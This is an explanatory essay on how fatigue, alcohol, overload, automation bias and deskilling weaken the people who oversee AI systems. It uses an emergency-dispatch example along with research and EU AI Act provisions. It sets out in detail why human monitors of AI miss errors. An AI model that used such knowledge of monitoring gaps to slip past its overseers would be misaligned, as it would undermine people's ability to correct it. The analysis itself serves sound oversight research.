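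In 2018, the philosophers Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven proposed two conditions for meaningful human control, called tracking and tracing. Tracking means that the system responds to the relevant human reasons for and against an action. A weapon that keeps firing at surrendering soldiers fails this condition, no matter who operates it. Tracing means that the outcome can be traced back to at least one person involved in designing or using the system who understands both what it can do and that others may rightly hold them responsible for its effects.

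Tracing therefore requires a person who understands both the machine and their own moral position, but that person need not be the one on duty. In the dispatch centre, the trace might lead past the exhausted dispatcher to the manager who put her on alone for the night. That helps to settle who should answer for a late ambulance, but it does not get the ambulance sent sooner. An organisation could satisfy tracing even if nobody was alert enough to notice the error.

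Safety engineers have since addressed the overseer's condition more directly. Johnsen and Park (2025), in *Meaningful human control in digitalization, automation/AI, and remote oversight*, define meaningful human control as the ability of a system of people, technology and organisation to be controlled by humans so as to avoid accidents, "subject to human abilities and limitations". They say an organisation must maintain people's physical and mental condition while the system is running. Drawing on accidents and on expert interviews in fields such as oil and gas and transport, they also observe that people can need ten minutes to take in a crisis, understand it and act correctly. On this view, a design that gives the overseer thirty seconds to respond would not provide meaningful control, even if the overseer were well rested.

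### Four conditions for an effective overseer

Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024) give the most detailed account of what the individual overseer needs, in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*. They treat "effective" and "meaningful" as synonyms and take the purpose of oversight to be reducing risk. They propose that an overseer is effective if and only if she has causal power, epistemic access, self-control and fitting intentions. Their reasoning is that a person can reliably avert a danger only if some available action would avert it, she knows about the danger and the action, she is able to carry the action out, and she wants to.

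Causal power is the ability to make a real difference to the system or its effects. The dispatcher has it because crews follow her order when she changes the list. She would lose it if the software re-sorted the list every minute and undid her changes. Reordering the list would then be what Sterz and colleagues call a pseudo-option. The EDPS describes a 2020 case in which this power was missing. Ofqual, the English exams regulator, used an algorithm to standardise school grades, and about 40% of students received lower grades than their teachers had predicted. An external advisory group had no power to change how Ofqual applied the algorithm.

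Epistemic access means knowing enough about the situation to choose the right action. For the man with the aching jaw, the dispatcher needs to know that jaw pain and nausea can signal a heart attack and that the software has put him ninth. It would also help to know that the software tends to underrate callers who do not mention chest pain. She does not need perfect knowledge, but she will not learn enough from a screen that shows only names and positions, or from a detailed one if the queue leaves her two seconds for each entry.

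Fitting intentions are those that suit the overseer's role, which means wanting to reduce risk while giving proper weight to other people's interests. A dispatcher could care about her callers and still leave a doubtful ranking alone because the centre demands a written report for every change. Sterz and colleagues warn that although accountability can keep people attentive, it can also discourage them from overriding an output if they expect to have trouble justifying the change.

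An employer can create poor intentions in the people who oversee a system, as happened in Australia's Robodebt scheme, which the EDPS uses as its example. Between 2016 and 2019, the scheme compared welfare recipients' declared income with tax records and sent debt notices when the two did not match. Staff were formally responsible for checking the notices and could in theory override them. But internal policies and targets put the number of notices ahead of their accuracy, and many staff processed them without proper review. They were doing what their managers rewarded, so carelessness alone does not explain their behaviour.

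Sterz and colleagues treat effectiveness as a matter of degree. When they call an overseer effective, they mean effective enough for the context, and they deliberately leave open how much is enough. This makes the account adaptable, but a deployer needs a threshold to judge whether a tired overseer is still effective enough, and the account doesn't provide one.

### What self-control requires

Fatigue and intoxication most directly affect self-control, which Sterz and colleagues define as the ability to decide on any available course of action and follow through. They say overseers must be in their right state of mind, free in their actions, and able to keep their attention on the task. Someone could lack self-control, they write, because of severe sleep deprivation, the influence of substances or an active seizure.

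The definition of self-control is narrower than the explanation of it. At four in the morning, the dispatcher can still decide to move the man up the list, and she can do it with two clicks. By the definition alone, she has self-control, and her problem is a poor grasp of the situation. Ordinary tiredness counts against her self-control only because the explanation also requires her to keep her attention on the task.

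Sterz and colleagues partly resolve this by treating self-control as something on which the other abilities often depend. For example, someone who cannot concentrate on a list will not learn what is on it. Their overview of helpful and harmful factors accordingly lists exhaustion as a threat to self-control, epistemic access and fitting intentions, but not to causal power. It lists time pressure as a threat to epistemic access and causal power. A deployer may therefore have to fix different things for an exhausted dispatcher than for an overloaded one, and a better override button would not be enough by itself for either.

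The paper does not specify how impaired someone must be before self-control is gone. It refers to "severely" sleep-deprived people without giving a number of hours, and it mentions substances without giving amounts. It is a conceptual analysis, and it acknowledges that linking particular factors to particular conditions will need considerable empirical research. It supports the claim that an overseer can be too tired or too drunk to be effective, but it cannot establish that the dispatcher reached that point in her tenth hour.

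A person can also lose self-control without having done anything unusual. Sterz and colleagues imagine a job overseeing a fleet of autonomous vehicles, so dull that a normal person cannot help letting their mind wander. The job itself would then make oversight ineffective, and replacing the overseer would not help. Self-control does not require slow deliberation, however. Someone who instinctively hits the stop button milliseconds before a factory robot injures a colleague still counts as self-controlled, which helps to explain why a tired overseer may still cope with an unmistakable alarm.

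According to Sterz and colleagues, causal power, epistemic access and self-control together make a person morally responsible, so someone who lacks self-control is not responsible for the error she misses. That seems fair to a dispatcher whose employer gave her an impossible roster, but too generous to one who arrived drunk. Philosophers usually answer by tracing responsibility back to an earlier moment, as people do with a drunk driver who was sober when he chose to drink. The drunk dispatcher can then be blamed for the missed call, but there was still no effective oversight of the system when the call came in. The deployer can also share responsibility. Sterz and colleagues caution that their concept is not a blueprint for legal responsibility.

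They also compare their conditions with the AI Act, using the text the European Parliament approved before the Council formally adopted it. They link the abilities in Article 14(4) to disregard an output and to stop the system to self-control. In Article 26(2), which covers the deployer's choice and support of overseers, they find only epistemic access and causal power. If they are right, the self-control condition has its clearest basis in the software company's duties, although the deployer schedules the overseers' shifts. Reading "support" in Article 26(2) broadly would reduce this mismatch.

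### Agency instead of self-control

The EDPS adopts the four conditions in its 2025 paper but words the third differently. It writes in the summary that the person should have "agency" and must therefore be able to override the system's decision when appropriate. It explains elsewhere that people lack agency when they have no real authority to depart from a recommendation or fear the consequences of doing so.

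This is a real problem, but it differs from the one Sterz and colleagues describe under self-control. It also overlaps with the first condition, that the system must provide the means to override it. A dispatcher whose managers encourage her to reorder the list has agency in the EDPS's sense even if she can barely stay awake. Elsewhere in the paper, the EDPS warns that people may not be in the right psychological or cognitive state to take control, but a checklist based on its four-point summary would omit the overseer's condition. The EDPS states that it is not offering a legal interpretation, so the different wording should not be taken as its view of what Article 14 requires.

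The EDPS also distinguishes meaningful oversight from effective oversight, terms that Sterz and colleagues use interchangeably. It defines meaningful oversight as active involvement that improves the quality of the system's decisions, not a formality or symbolic gesture. It defines oversight as effective when it has a tangible, positive impact on outcomes by preventing or reducing harm, promoting fairness, and making decisions better, more reliable and more accountable. The definitions overlap heavily, and both depend on results.

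If a person's involvement is meaningful only when it improves the system's decisions, the standard is demanding. Wilson and colleagues cite a review of more than a hundred studies in which people working with AI did worse on average than the better of the two alone. Where the AI outperformed people, adding a person reduced performance. Even an alert and conscientious person may therefore fail to meet the standard, and an organisation cannot establish that it has been met just by showing that the person took the job seriously.

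Where people rely heavily on a system's recommendations, the EDPS proposes a presumption of automation, meaning that the deployer should treat the system as though it were operating by itself and apply effective human oversight to it. One of its examples is a tool that police in Durham, England, introduced in 2017 to rate suspects' risk of reoffending as low, moderate or high. Officers still decided on custody or rehabilitation, but they frequently followed the tool. Similarly, an external audit of VioGén, a Spanish system for assessing the risk of domestic violence, found that police followed its recommendation in 95% of cases.

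The presumption is a sensible precaution because it requires an organisation that says its people are thinking for themselves to show it. However, it has no legal force, and a high rate of agreement can still mean that the recommendations are good. The deployer also still needs effective oversight. If the officers who follow the tool are supposed to provide it, little has changed unless the deployer also changes how they work. The EDPS suggests an interface that prompts them to think critically.

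### Why authority and information are not enough

An experiment by the Joint Research Centre, the European Commission's research service, supports the case for including intentions among the conditions. According to the EDPS's summary, 1,400 professionals made recruitment and lending decisions, some with recommendations from an AI system and some without. The researchers used two systems, only one of which was designed to reduce bias, and also held interviews and workshops.

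The professionals were no more likely to follow the fair recommendations than the unfair ones. They tended to put the company's interests ahead of fairness, whether the company had stated those interests or left them implicit. Seeing a recommendation and being free to depart from it was not enough to make them correct the biased system.

The summary does not make clear whether the participants knew which recommendations were biased, so some of the result may reflect poor information as well as unsuitable priorities. The experiment is also only indirectly relevant to degraded overseers, because it compared kinds of recommendation and did not test people who were tired or drunk. Still, if authority and access to the output are not enough to ensure good oversight by ordinary professionals, a deployer cannot cite those two things alone as evidence of good oversight when the professional is also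 exhausted.

### Having an ability and using it

The dispatcher can be able to correct the ranking in two senses. She may have the skill and authority to do it, which she keeps even while asleep at home, or she may be able to do it now, in her present state and with the time available. Alcohol can take away this present ability without affecting her skill. Even if she is able in both senses, she may not consider the call in front of her.

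British law contains both an opportunity test and an involvement test. Under the general rule in the *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025*, a person must be meaningfully involved in taking the decision. For the intelligence services, the same section treats a decision as entirely automated only if the process lacks "an opportunity for a human being to accept, reject or influence the decision". If an officer slept through that opportunity, the process would arguably still satisfy the intelligence services' rule, because the opportunity existed, but it is hard to see how it could satisfy the general rule.

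The abilities in Article 14(4) are closer to the opportunity test, since the provider must enable people to use them but cannot make anyone do so. This is reasonable, because an overseer who had to change something each time would make good rankings worse. Baum and Laux explain that leaving an output alone after careful review still has value, because an attentive overseer would have stopped the output had it been wrong.

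Requiring the dispatcher to confirm every ranking would produce evidence that she had acted, but she could click without thinking. The centre may be able to show that she had the skill and authority to move the man up the list. It would need different evidence to show that she could still recognise his symptoms after ten hours, and further evidence that she had thought about his call at all.

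## How do fatigue, alcohol and overload affect the ability to oversee?

Long watches and lost sleep make people miss things, but how much they miss depends heavily on the task. Much of the evidence comes from tests in which people press a button when something changes on a screen, which is far simpler than judging whether software has ranked an emergency call correctly. Two experiments gave sleep-deprived people an automated aid. Neither found that tired people relied on the aid more, and in one they checked it more carefully.

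### Oversight as signal detection

When a system fails without an alert, the overseer has to pick out a few wrong outputs from many right ones. Psychologists describe such tasks with signal detection theory. *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems* (Langer, Baum and Schlicker, 2024) applies the theory to people looking for inaccurate or unfair outputs.

An overseer's hit rate, H, is the share of wrong outputs on which she intervenes. The wrong outputs she leaves alone are misses. Her false-alarm rate, F, is the share of correct outputs on which she intervenes.

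Both rates depend on two things, as Skinner and Giesbrecht (2025), in *Beyond detection rate*, explain. Sensitivity is how well the person can tell wrong outputs from right ones. The criterion is how strong the evidence must be before she acts. If the evidence for each kind of output follows a bell curve of the same width, sensitivity is:

d' = z(H) − z(F)

Here z turns a proportion into a position on the standard bell curve, so z(50%) is 0, z(80%) is about 0.8416 and z(5%) is about −1.6449. Someone who intervenes equally often on right and wrong outputs has a d' of 0, however often she intervenes.

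Suppose the dispatch software ranks 1,000 calls and misplaces 20 of them. A rested dispatcher with a hit rate of 80% misses 4 of the 20. With a false-alarm rate of 5%, she also moves 49 of the 980 correctly placed calls. Her sensitivity (d') is about 2.49. If fatigue cuts her hit rate to 50% while her false-alarm rate stays at 5%, she misses 10 calls and her d' falls to about 1.64.

She could also miss 10 calls with no loss of sensitivity if she became more reluctant to act. The table also includes this case, and one in which a less sensitive dispatcher tries to compensate by intervening more readily.

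| Hypothetical dispatcher | H | F | Errors missed, of 20 | Needless changes, of 980 | d' |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rested | 80% | 5% | 4 | 49 | 2.49 |
| Less sensitive | 50% | 5% | 10 | 49 | 1.64 |
| Reluctant to intervene | 50% | 0.65% | 10 | about 6 | 2.49 |
| Less sensitive but eager | 80% | 21% | 4 | about 207 | 1.64 |

The less sensitive dispatcher needs rest, or a screen that makes misplaced calls easier to spot. The reluctant dispatcher can see the errors and may only need managers to stop demanding a written report for every change. Telling the less sensitive dispatcher to be more vigilant could bring her back to 4 missed errors, but she would also move about 207 calls that the software had ranked correctly, so some of those patients would wait longer.

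*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) suggests tracking how people's acceptance rates shift with fatigue. In this example, the rested dispatcher accepts 93.5% of the rankings, the less sensitive one 94.1% and the reluctant one 98.4%. A centre that tracked only this rate would probably notice the reluctance but could easily miss the loss of sensitivity, because the misplaced calls are such a small share of the total.

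The calculation also requires somebody to know which outputs were wrong, which is easier in dispatching than in recruitment.

### Long watches

The classic study of vigilance is Norman Mackworth's clock test, published in 1948. People watched a clock hand for rare irregularities in its movement and detected fewer as the two-hour session went on.

Later researchers have produced the same decline much faster. Skinner and Giesbrecht describe a task in which images appear one after another on a screen, most for 800 milliseconds and about one in ten for 1,120. Participants respond only to the longer ones, and their performance starts to fall within three minutes. A dispatcher's work is more varied and the calls matter to her, so this result doesn't show that her attention fails after three minutes. But the decline can begin long before she seems exhausted.

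Skinner and Giesbrecht mainly object that researchers have often treated a falling hit rate as proof of falling sensitivity. People might have become less willing to respond, perhaps because they had learned how rare the targets were. False alarms would help distinguish the two explanations, since they should become more common if sensitivity falls and less common if people become less willing to respond. In many classic tasks, though, participants make so few false alarms that the rate has no room to fall. The research therefore establishes that people miss more targets as a watch goes on, but the reason is less clear.

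*Autopilot, Mind Wandering, and the Out of the Loop Performance Problem*, a review of research on pilots and other people who monitor automation, distinguishes failing vigilance from complacency. In complacency, someone working with a system that fails once in ten million hours tends to underestimate the chance that it will fail today. Although a break may restore attention, it will not change that estimate. The review also cites several studies that found people could not sustain attention efficiently for hours, which suggests that even well-rested people would leave gaps if each had to watch all night.

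### Lost sleep

In 2003, Hans Van Dongen and colleagues published an experiment with 48 healthy adults on the effects of sleeping too little for days. Some participants spent four, six or eight hours in bed each night for two weeks, while others went without sleep for three nights. The four-hour and six-hour groups got steadily worse at tests of attention and thinking, and the four-hour group declined more.

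*What Do Two Weeks of Six-Hour Nights Do to Performance?*, a commentary on the experiment by the vendor soon.works, points out that the six-hour group was as impaired on measures of attention and working memory as people are after one night without sleep. Only the four-hour group was as impaired as people are after two, and only on those measures. People often overstate the result by quoting it as showing that six-hour nights do as much damage as two nights without sleep.

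A separate experiment, *Patterns of performance degradation and restoration during sleep restriction and subsequent recovery* (2003), supports the finding that the effects build up. Its 66 volunteers spent three, five, seven or nine hours in bed each night for a week. Among the 18 who had three hours, responses slower than half a second on a reaction test became steadily more frequent over the seven days.

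Van Dongen's participants were also poor judges of their own condition. Their sleepiness ratings rose when the short nights began but increased only slightly afterwards, even as their performance kept falling. The ratings did not differ significantly between the four-hour and six-hour groups. After two weeks of short nights, the dispatcher could honestly tell her supervisor that she felt much as she had the week before, although her performance had got worse.

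Lack of sleep may also change how willing an overseer is to intervene, but it is hard to predict in which direction. The review *Predicting and mitigating fatigue effects due to sleep deprivation* cites a study in which people scored lower on assertiveness and higher on impulsivity after two nights without sleep. Low assertiveness might stop an overseer from overruling the system, while impulsivity might make her overrule it too quickly. The review adds that tired people tend to value short-term rewards more. That could favour leaving a doubtful ranking alone, which saves effort now and causes trouble only later. However, two sleepless nights are well beyond an ordinary night shift, and questionnaire scores are only indirect evidence of how an overseer would decide whether to move a call up the list.

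Sleep loss also makes it harder to adapt to unexpected changes, according to a Washington State University experiment described in Ferguson's article for the university, *Research shows sleep loss impedes decision making in crisis*. An overseer needs this ability when software that has worked properly all night starts to fail in an unfamiliar way.

### Sleep loss with an automated aid

In 2011, psychologists in Berlin published an experiment that resembles a night shift with a decision aid. They asked 32 engineering students to supervise a simulated life-support system that kept oxygen, pressure and other conditions within limits. When an alarm signalled a fault, the student had to find the cause and order the right repair. Half the students had an aid that only diagnosed the fault, and the rest had one that also carried out the response once they confirmed the diagnosis.

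Each student worked one session from 10 a.m. to 2 p.m. and another from 4 a.m. to 8 a.m., after more than 20 hours awake. Half did the day session first. Each session had five 40-minute blocks, and the students worked without the aid in the first and last. The aid was right every time until the end of the fourth block of the second session, when it gave a wrong diagnosis. The researchers had told everyone that the aid was reliable but not perfect, and had warned them to check its diagnoses before ordering a repair.

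Of the 16 students who saw the wrong diagnosis by day, 7 followed it, compared with only 1 of the 16 who saw it at night. The students checked more at night, although the researchers had expected tired students to save effort by checking less. They looked up 97% of the readings they needed to verify a diagnosis at night, against 92% by day, and took 22.7 seconds before ordering a repair, against 19.6. Tiredness could have slowed them down, but it would not by itself have made them look up more readings.

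The size of the difference in wrong diagnoses is very uncertain, because there were only eight mistakes and each student faced just one such test. The effect size, eta squared, was 0.19, so the time of the session explained roughly a fifth of the variation in who followed the wrong diagnosis. The effect sizes for checking were smaller, at 0.13 for the readings and 0.18 for the time spent checking, but these results are more dependable because they compare the same students by day and at night over many faults.

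The extra care had drawbacks. Students rated the night work as more effortful, and as the night went on they became slower at the secondary task of confirming a communications link. Students using the more automated aid identified faults as quickly at night as by day. When they had to work without it in the last block, they had considerably more difficulty at night than by day, whereas students with the simpler aid did not. An overseer who copes well while the system works may therefore struggle to take over when it stops.

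The students' task also differed from the dispatcher's in an important way, because an alarm told them about every fault. They always knew when there was a diagnosis to check, and they could check it by looking up a few readings. Nothing tells the dispatcher that the man with the aching jaw deserves a second look. The experiment is good evidence that tired people can check carefully when prompted, but much weaker evidence about whether they notice an error that nothing has pointed out.

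The researchers suggested that the students were compensating for their tiredness, either to avoid mistakes or to stay awake. If so, the compensation probably depends on people knowing that they are impaired. The students felt sleepy after 20 hours awake, but Van Dongen's participants were much less aware of their decline after two weeks of short nights. An overseer with a long-standing sleep debt might therefore not make the same effort, though neither experiment tested this.

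*Dissociable effects of fatigue on performance and metacognition from automatic target cuing* (Smith, Kracinovich and colleagues, 2025) reports a more recent experiment, with results from 36 active-duty US military personnel formally trained to search sonar images of the seabed for threats. They did four sessions within about 24 hours, at 7 a.m., 6 p.m., 12.30 a.m. and 7 a.m. the next day. In three of the sessions, an automated aid circled each object that it classified as the main kind of target, and the participants accepted or rejected its suggestion. Like the systems in service, the aid circled some harmless objects and missed some real targets.

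Before the last session, participants rated their sleepiness at about 8 on a nine-point scale, twice as high as on the previous morning. With the aid, they still found 78% of the main targets, compared with 79% when alert. They accepted 23% of the aid's wrong suggestions, compared with 27% when alert, but the evidence for this difference was too weak to count it as a change. Sensitivity also stayed at around 0.6 on A', a measure that Smith and colleagues considered better suited to rare targets than d'. Guessing would give 0.5 on that scale, so performance had little room to decline.

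Fatigue raised the participants' average confidence in their false alarms from 2.11 to 2.46 on a five-point scale, while their confidence in hits stayed about the same. This could weaken any arrangement in which an overseer asks for a second opinion only when unsure. The participants' trust in the aid also fell, from 3.40 to 2.91 on a seven-point scale, but they kept using it in much the same way.

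The aid may not be the reason performance held steady. No participants worked without it while tired, and an earlier study by the same group had found that trained personnel also kept up their performance without one. Smith and colleagues think expertise and practice are the more likely explanation. The most tiring sessions always came last, so practice could have hidden some of the harm from fatigue.

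The military participants did not clearly show the extra checking seen in Berlin. They became faster, taking 73 minutes over the last session compared with 103 when alert, and were not clearly better at rejecting wrong suggestions. The tasks differ too much for this to count as a failed replication. Together, the two studies weaken the common assumption that tired people will let the machine decide, at least after a single night without sleep and in a task they know well.

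### Alcohol

Alcohol is a familiar yardstick for impairment because many workplaces and traffic laws already set limits for it. Drew Dawson and Kathryn Reid's *Fatigue, alcohol and performance impairment* (*Nature*, 1997), cited in *The link between fatigue and safety*, is the best-known attempt to measure fatigue against it. The paper compares the effect of staying awake for a long time with that of a rising blood alcohol level.

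A comparison like this makes the risk of fatigue vivid, but it holds only for the ability the researchers measured. Two people with the same score on a coordination test can still differ in how readily they overrule a machine or how well they recognise the signs of a heart attack. A blood alcohol equivalent based on the dispatcher's hours would therefore not show that her oversight was as poor as a drunk person's in every respect.

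The tired students in Berlin checked the aid more carefully, but that is no reason to expect a drunk overseer to do the same. Smith and colleagues barred their participants from drinking and checked with a breathalyser, so their results cannot show how alcohol affects the use of an aid, or what happens when an overseer is both tired and drunk. The case for expecting poor oversight from a drunk overseer rests on alcohol's general effects on attention and judgement, and how much it impairs the supervision of AI remains uncertain.

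### Too many outputs to check

The Berlin figures roughly illustrate how overload reduces checking. A student who needed 19.6 seconds per diagnosis could handle about 184 in an hour of uninterrupted work, while one who needed 22.7 seconds could handle about 159. If 170 arrived every hour, the faster student could examine them all, but the slower one would leave about 11 unexamined. The careful checking that protected the tired students therefore requires spare time, which an overloaded overseer does not have. The Berlin psychologists suspected that the effect might occur only when the workload is fairly low.

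False alerts make matters worse because they take up time and change how people respond to the next alert. Smith and colleagues cite an experiment by Dixon and Wickens in which people supervising a simulated drone were less likely to respond quickly and accurately to the system's alerts when it raised many false alarms. In signal detection terms, an overseer who has learned that most alerts are false may demand more evidence before acting, which lowers her hit rate even though she can still tell a real problem from a false one.

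The kind of false alert matters as well as the number. In a luggage-screening study that Smith and colleagues also cite, people detected threats more accurately when the aid's false alarms were for objects that looked clearly different from the threats. In another experiment, people lost trust in an aid that made mistakes on easy targets, even when it was perfect on difficult ones. Obvious mistakes may keep an overseer engaged but also persuade her that the aid is not worth using, so a provider cannot assume that removing only those mistakes will improve oversight.

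Fatigue and workload can also combine. *The effects of sleep loss on young drivers' performance*, a systematic review, describes a driving-simulator study of 26 people aged 18 to 26 who had slept for three hours, five hours or a normal night. When they were short of sleep, their position in the lane varied more if they were also doing subtraction sums than if they were only driving. The effect was medium to large (Cohen's d = 0.79), but there was no significant effect on how far they drifted from the centre of the lane. Steering is a different skill from checking an AI system's output, but the study gives some reason to worry about an exhausted dispatcher who has to answer the radio while she reads the list.

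*Connectedness, Cognitive Load, and Human-AI Oversight in Cyber Operations* (2026) argues that the working environment largely determines a person's capacity to oversee AI, and that software should account for fatigue when it sends people cases. This is sensible, but predicting how tired a particular person will be remains a problem.

*Fatigue-Aware Learning to Defer via Constrained Optimisation* (2026) models that decline mathematically for software that decides which cases to handle itself and which to pass to a human expert. In its simulations, the expert improves at first and then gets worse as cases accumulate, following an assumed curve. Only the cases passed to the expert tire her. That may be reasonable for someone who sees only those cases, but not for a dispatcher on the loop, who has to watch every ranking, including the ones she leaves alone. Because its fatigue curves are simulated,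 the paper can help compare ways of sharing out work, but it cannot show when a real overseer will start to miss errors.

### From the laboratory to the night shift

Of these experiments, the sonar study is the closest to current practice in supervising AI, because its aid behaved like a machine-learning tool for recognising objects in images. Its participants knew the work and had to find targets the aid had missed, with no alarm to help them. The clock test and the reaction tests isolate attention better but leave out most of what makes oversight difficult, such as understanding what an output means and deciding whether to overrule it.

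All of these experiments also took place under observation, often with young and healthy volunteers. People may be able to make an extra effort for one night in a laboratory that they cannot repeat on every night shift. But a dispatcher knows that lives depend on her, which may help her stay alert longer than a volunteer watching a clock. The experiments could therefore overstate or understate the impairment at work.

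Gaube and colleagues point out that successful oversight also depends on how detectable the errors are. A tired dispatcher may well notice that the software has ranked a cardiac arrest last, even if she overlooks the man with the aching jaw.

In Van Dongen's experiment, lapses on the reaction test rose almost in a straight line with the total time that people had spent awake beyond 15.84 hours (standard error 0.73 hours) a day. This figure does not by itself justify a rule that nobody may oversee a system after sixteen hours awake. It comes from a statistical model of lapses in a simple test of alertness, and it marks roughly where lapses begin to build up, not where a person becomes unable to do a job. In the sonar study, trained personnel were well past sixteen hours awake in the last session and found as many targets as before.

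Other tasks show equally mixed results. *The effect of sleep restriction on cognitive performance in elite cognitive performers*, a systematic review, includes a study of 12 oil-refinery process operators who ran a simulated distillation process after sleeping for about 3.7 hours instead of 7.1. Time without production did not change significantly, although a sample of 12 could easily miss a real effect. In another study in the review, 15 soldiers detected fewer high-value targets in a shooting simulation after two nights with two hours for sleep each night, but not after one. Their accuracy in hitting enemy targets did not change significantly after either one or two nights.

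Practice can outweigh fatigue for a while. *Sleep, time, and space*, a review of research on pilots, lorry drivers and astronauts, describes nine volunteers who stayed awake for 28 hours while learning to capture objects in a spaceflight simulator. They made more successful captures by the end because they were still learning. An overseer new to a system might also improve during her first night shift, and testing her only on that night would make fatigue look harmless.

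Sleep loss can affect some decisions but not others, even within one task. In *Effects of Sleep Deprivation on Performance during a Change Signal Task*, people had to switch to a different response when signaled. Without sleep, they made about twice as many errors as usual on switching trials where errors were normally unlikely, but their error rate did not change on switching trials where errors were normally common. An overall error rate would not have shown this difference.

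People also vary in how well they tolerate lost sleep. In an experiment published by researchers in Philadelphia in 2004, 21 healthy adults each went without sleep for 36 hours on three occasions. Those who did badly on one occasion tended to do badly on the others, even when the researchers changed how much they had slept in the week before. How bad people felt, how much their attention suffered and how much their thinking suffered varied separately, so those who felt worst were not necessarily the most impaired. Two dispatchers awake for the same number of hours could therefore differ considerably in how well they oversaw the software, and asking which of them felt more tired might not identify the one who was missing calls.

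The time of day complicates the count further. The Berlin researchers timed their night session for the low point of the body clock, so their students were both short of sleep and working at a bad hour. The dispatcher is at the same low point just after four in the morning. Her timesheet shows that she is in the tenth hour of her shift, but she may have been awake for about eleven hours, if she got up at five in the afternoon just before work, or about twenty-one, if she got up at seven the previous morning.

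## Does working with AI weaken the person who oversees it?

Working with the software can make a dispatcher a worse overseer, even if she comes to work rested and sober. She may start to trust it too much, lose track of what is happening in the queue, or forget how to rank calls herself. Experiments have shown for decades that people trust automation too readily. The evidence that AI erodes professional skill is newer, and the two main studies disagree.

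### Bainbridge's argument

*Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) describes this problem in industrial plants, with some examples from aircraft. A designer who thinks people are unreliable automates as much as possible and leaves operators the tasks the designer could not automate. One of those tasks is taking over when the automation fails. Something unusual is probably wrong at that point, so the operator needs more skill and a lighter workload than usual. But automation tends to leave operators without practice and then suddenly give them everything to do.

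Her clearest example is a physical skill, moving a plant to a new level of output. Experienced workers make few adjustments and the output changes smoothly, while beginners make it swing above and below the target. This skill fades without use, so an expert who has spent years watching the automation may now control the plant like a beginner. He will also find it hard to tell whether a swing in output comes from a fault in the plant or from an adjustment he misjudged.

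Knowledge fades too, since people recall best what they use often. They also learn how a process behaves mainly by acting on it and seeing what happens, so someone who only watches learns less. Bainbridge reported a concern that automated plants were relying on the skills of workers who had once run them by hand, and that later generations would not have those skills. The dispatch centre will face the same problem once everyone who used to rank calls without AI has retired. Their successors will never have had the skills, so they would be unprepared rather than degraded, and rest or refresher training would not fix that.

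Bainbridge also doubted that people could check a computer's decisions in real time. She asked how a human could know which of the computer's decisions to accept if the organisation had automated them because human judgement wasn't good enough. This objection is weaker in dispatching, because software can rank calls better than people on average and still make some mistakes that a person would recognise at once, such as ranking a likely heart attack ninth.

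Much of her paper concerns manual control, and she argues from industrial experience rather than from an experiment. But the European Parliament also recognized the problem. In an opinion that Laux and Ruschemeier quote, it warned that people who work with AI can "miss opportunities to gain experience and refine their skills", a danger that Article 14 does not mention.

### Trusting a system that is usually right

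In classic flight-simulator studies, professional pilots failed to act on problems that the automation had missed, or followed its faulty prompts without cross-checking them. According to the World Economic Forum's 2026 opinion article *The oversight paradox*, error rates were around 55% even when the pilots had the information they needed to catch the mistake.

Experience does not fully protect people either. In the 2023 mammography experiment, wrong suggestions made even the most experienced radiologists less accurate. Rest also fails to fully protect them, since most of the Berlin students who followed the aid's wrong diagnosis were working during the day.

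Laux and Ruschemeier note that researchers often explain automation bias as a lack of attention or as misdirected attention. Some of this inattention is reasonable. If the ranking software misplaces 20 calls in 1,000, a dispatcher who checks every call will find that the software was right 98% of the time. Each uneventful shift gives her another reason to check less.

The World Economic Forum article concludes that better AI can make oversight weaker. That is plausible, but weaker oversight need not mean worse results. Suppose the dispatcher catches 80% of the 20 misplaced calls, so 4 get past her. The provider then improves the software until it misplaces only 5 calls in 1,000, and she relaxes so much that she catches only 20% of them, so 4 still get past her. The callers are no worse off, but she now corrects 1 error instead of 16. If the software later develops a fault and starts misplacing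 50 calls, she will still be checking as if errors were rare, and 40 will get past her until she notices the change.

### Losing track of the situation

Situation awareness is psychologists' term for perceiving and understanding what is going on around a task. People who do the task themselves gain much of this awareness as they work, while those who only watch have to make a deliberate effort to gain it and usually have little reason to.

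Bainbridge observed that workers at manually controlled plants might arrive fifteen to thirty minutes before taking over, to get a feel for the process. They were working out what would probably happen next and what they might have to do about it, which takes longer than reading the dials. Someone who has to step in suddenly has to act before working this out.

Suppose the ranking software crashes with thirty calls waiting. A dispatcher who had ranked the calls herself would remember that the woman who fell has rung twice and that a crew is already on its way to the child with asthma. A dispatcher who had only glanced at the software's list would have to reread it. She might need much less than fifteen minutes, since a list of calls is simpler than a chemical plant, but some callers cannot wait even five minutes.

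Automation can also hide a developing fault. A control system that keeps correcting for a leak will hold the readings steady until it can no longer compensate, and by then the person taking over has a much bigger problem. For this reason Bainbridge wanted automatic systems to fail obviously. She doubted that making people keep a log would hold their attention, because they can write down numbers without noticing what they are.

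She also knew of a plant where managers had to be present at night because the workers would otherwise switch the process to manual. She linked this to monitoring being a dull job that still carries a lot of responsibility. The workers who switched to manual may well have been better prepared for a breakdown than colleagues who left the automation on.

People regain situation awareness fairly quickly once they have time to look. Rest is the wrong remedy and may even make the loss worse for a while, because the queue keeps changing while the dispatcher is on a break.

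### Losing the skill

The best-known evidence that professionals lose skill by working with AI comes from colonoscopy. Endoscopists use a camera to look for adenomas, growths in the bowel that can turn into cancer. A standard measure of their performance is the share of examinations in which they find at least one adenoma. AI detection software marks suspicious spots on the screen for them.

Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied four Polish centres that introduced such software in late 2021 and then used it on some days but not others. The study compared examinations done without AI in the three months before the software was introduced and in the three months after. Each of the 19 endoscopists had performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies, and they had been in practice for almost 28 years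 on average.

Before the software arrived, they found at least one adenoma in 226 of 795 patients, or 28.4%. Afterwards, on days without AI, they found one in 145 of 648, or 22.4%. The fall of 6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5) is unlikely to be due to chance alone, but its size is uncertain. The fall remained after the researchers adjusted for the patients' age, sex and alarm symptoms such as bleeding.

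The main objection is that nobody randomly assigned endoscopists to work with or without AI, and the study had no comparison group of centres that never introduced it. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a critical review of AI and clinical reasoning, lists changes over time, a different mix of patients and the season as other possible explanations. Patients in the later period were slightly younger and included more men, and 37% of all cases had no recorded reason for the examination. The researchers could adjust for age and sex, but not for unrecorded differences. Detection fell at all four centres, though by very different amounts, according to The Hospitalist. The review found no other study with direct evidence of lost skill.

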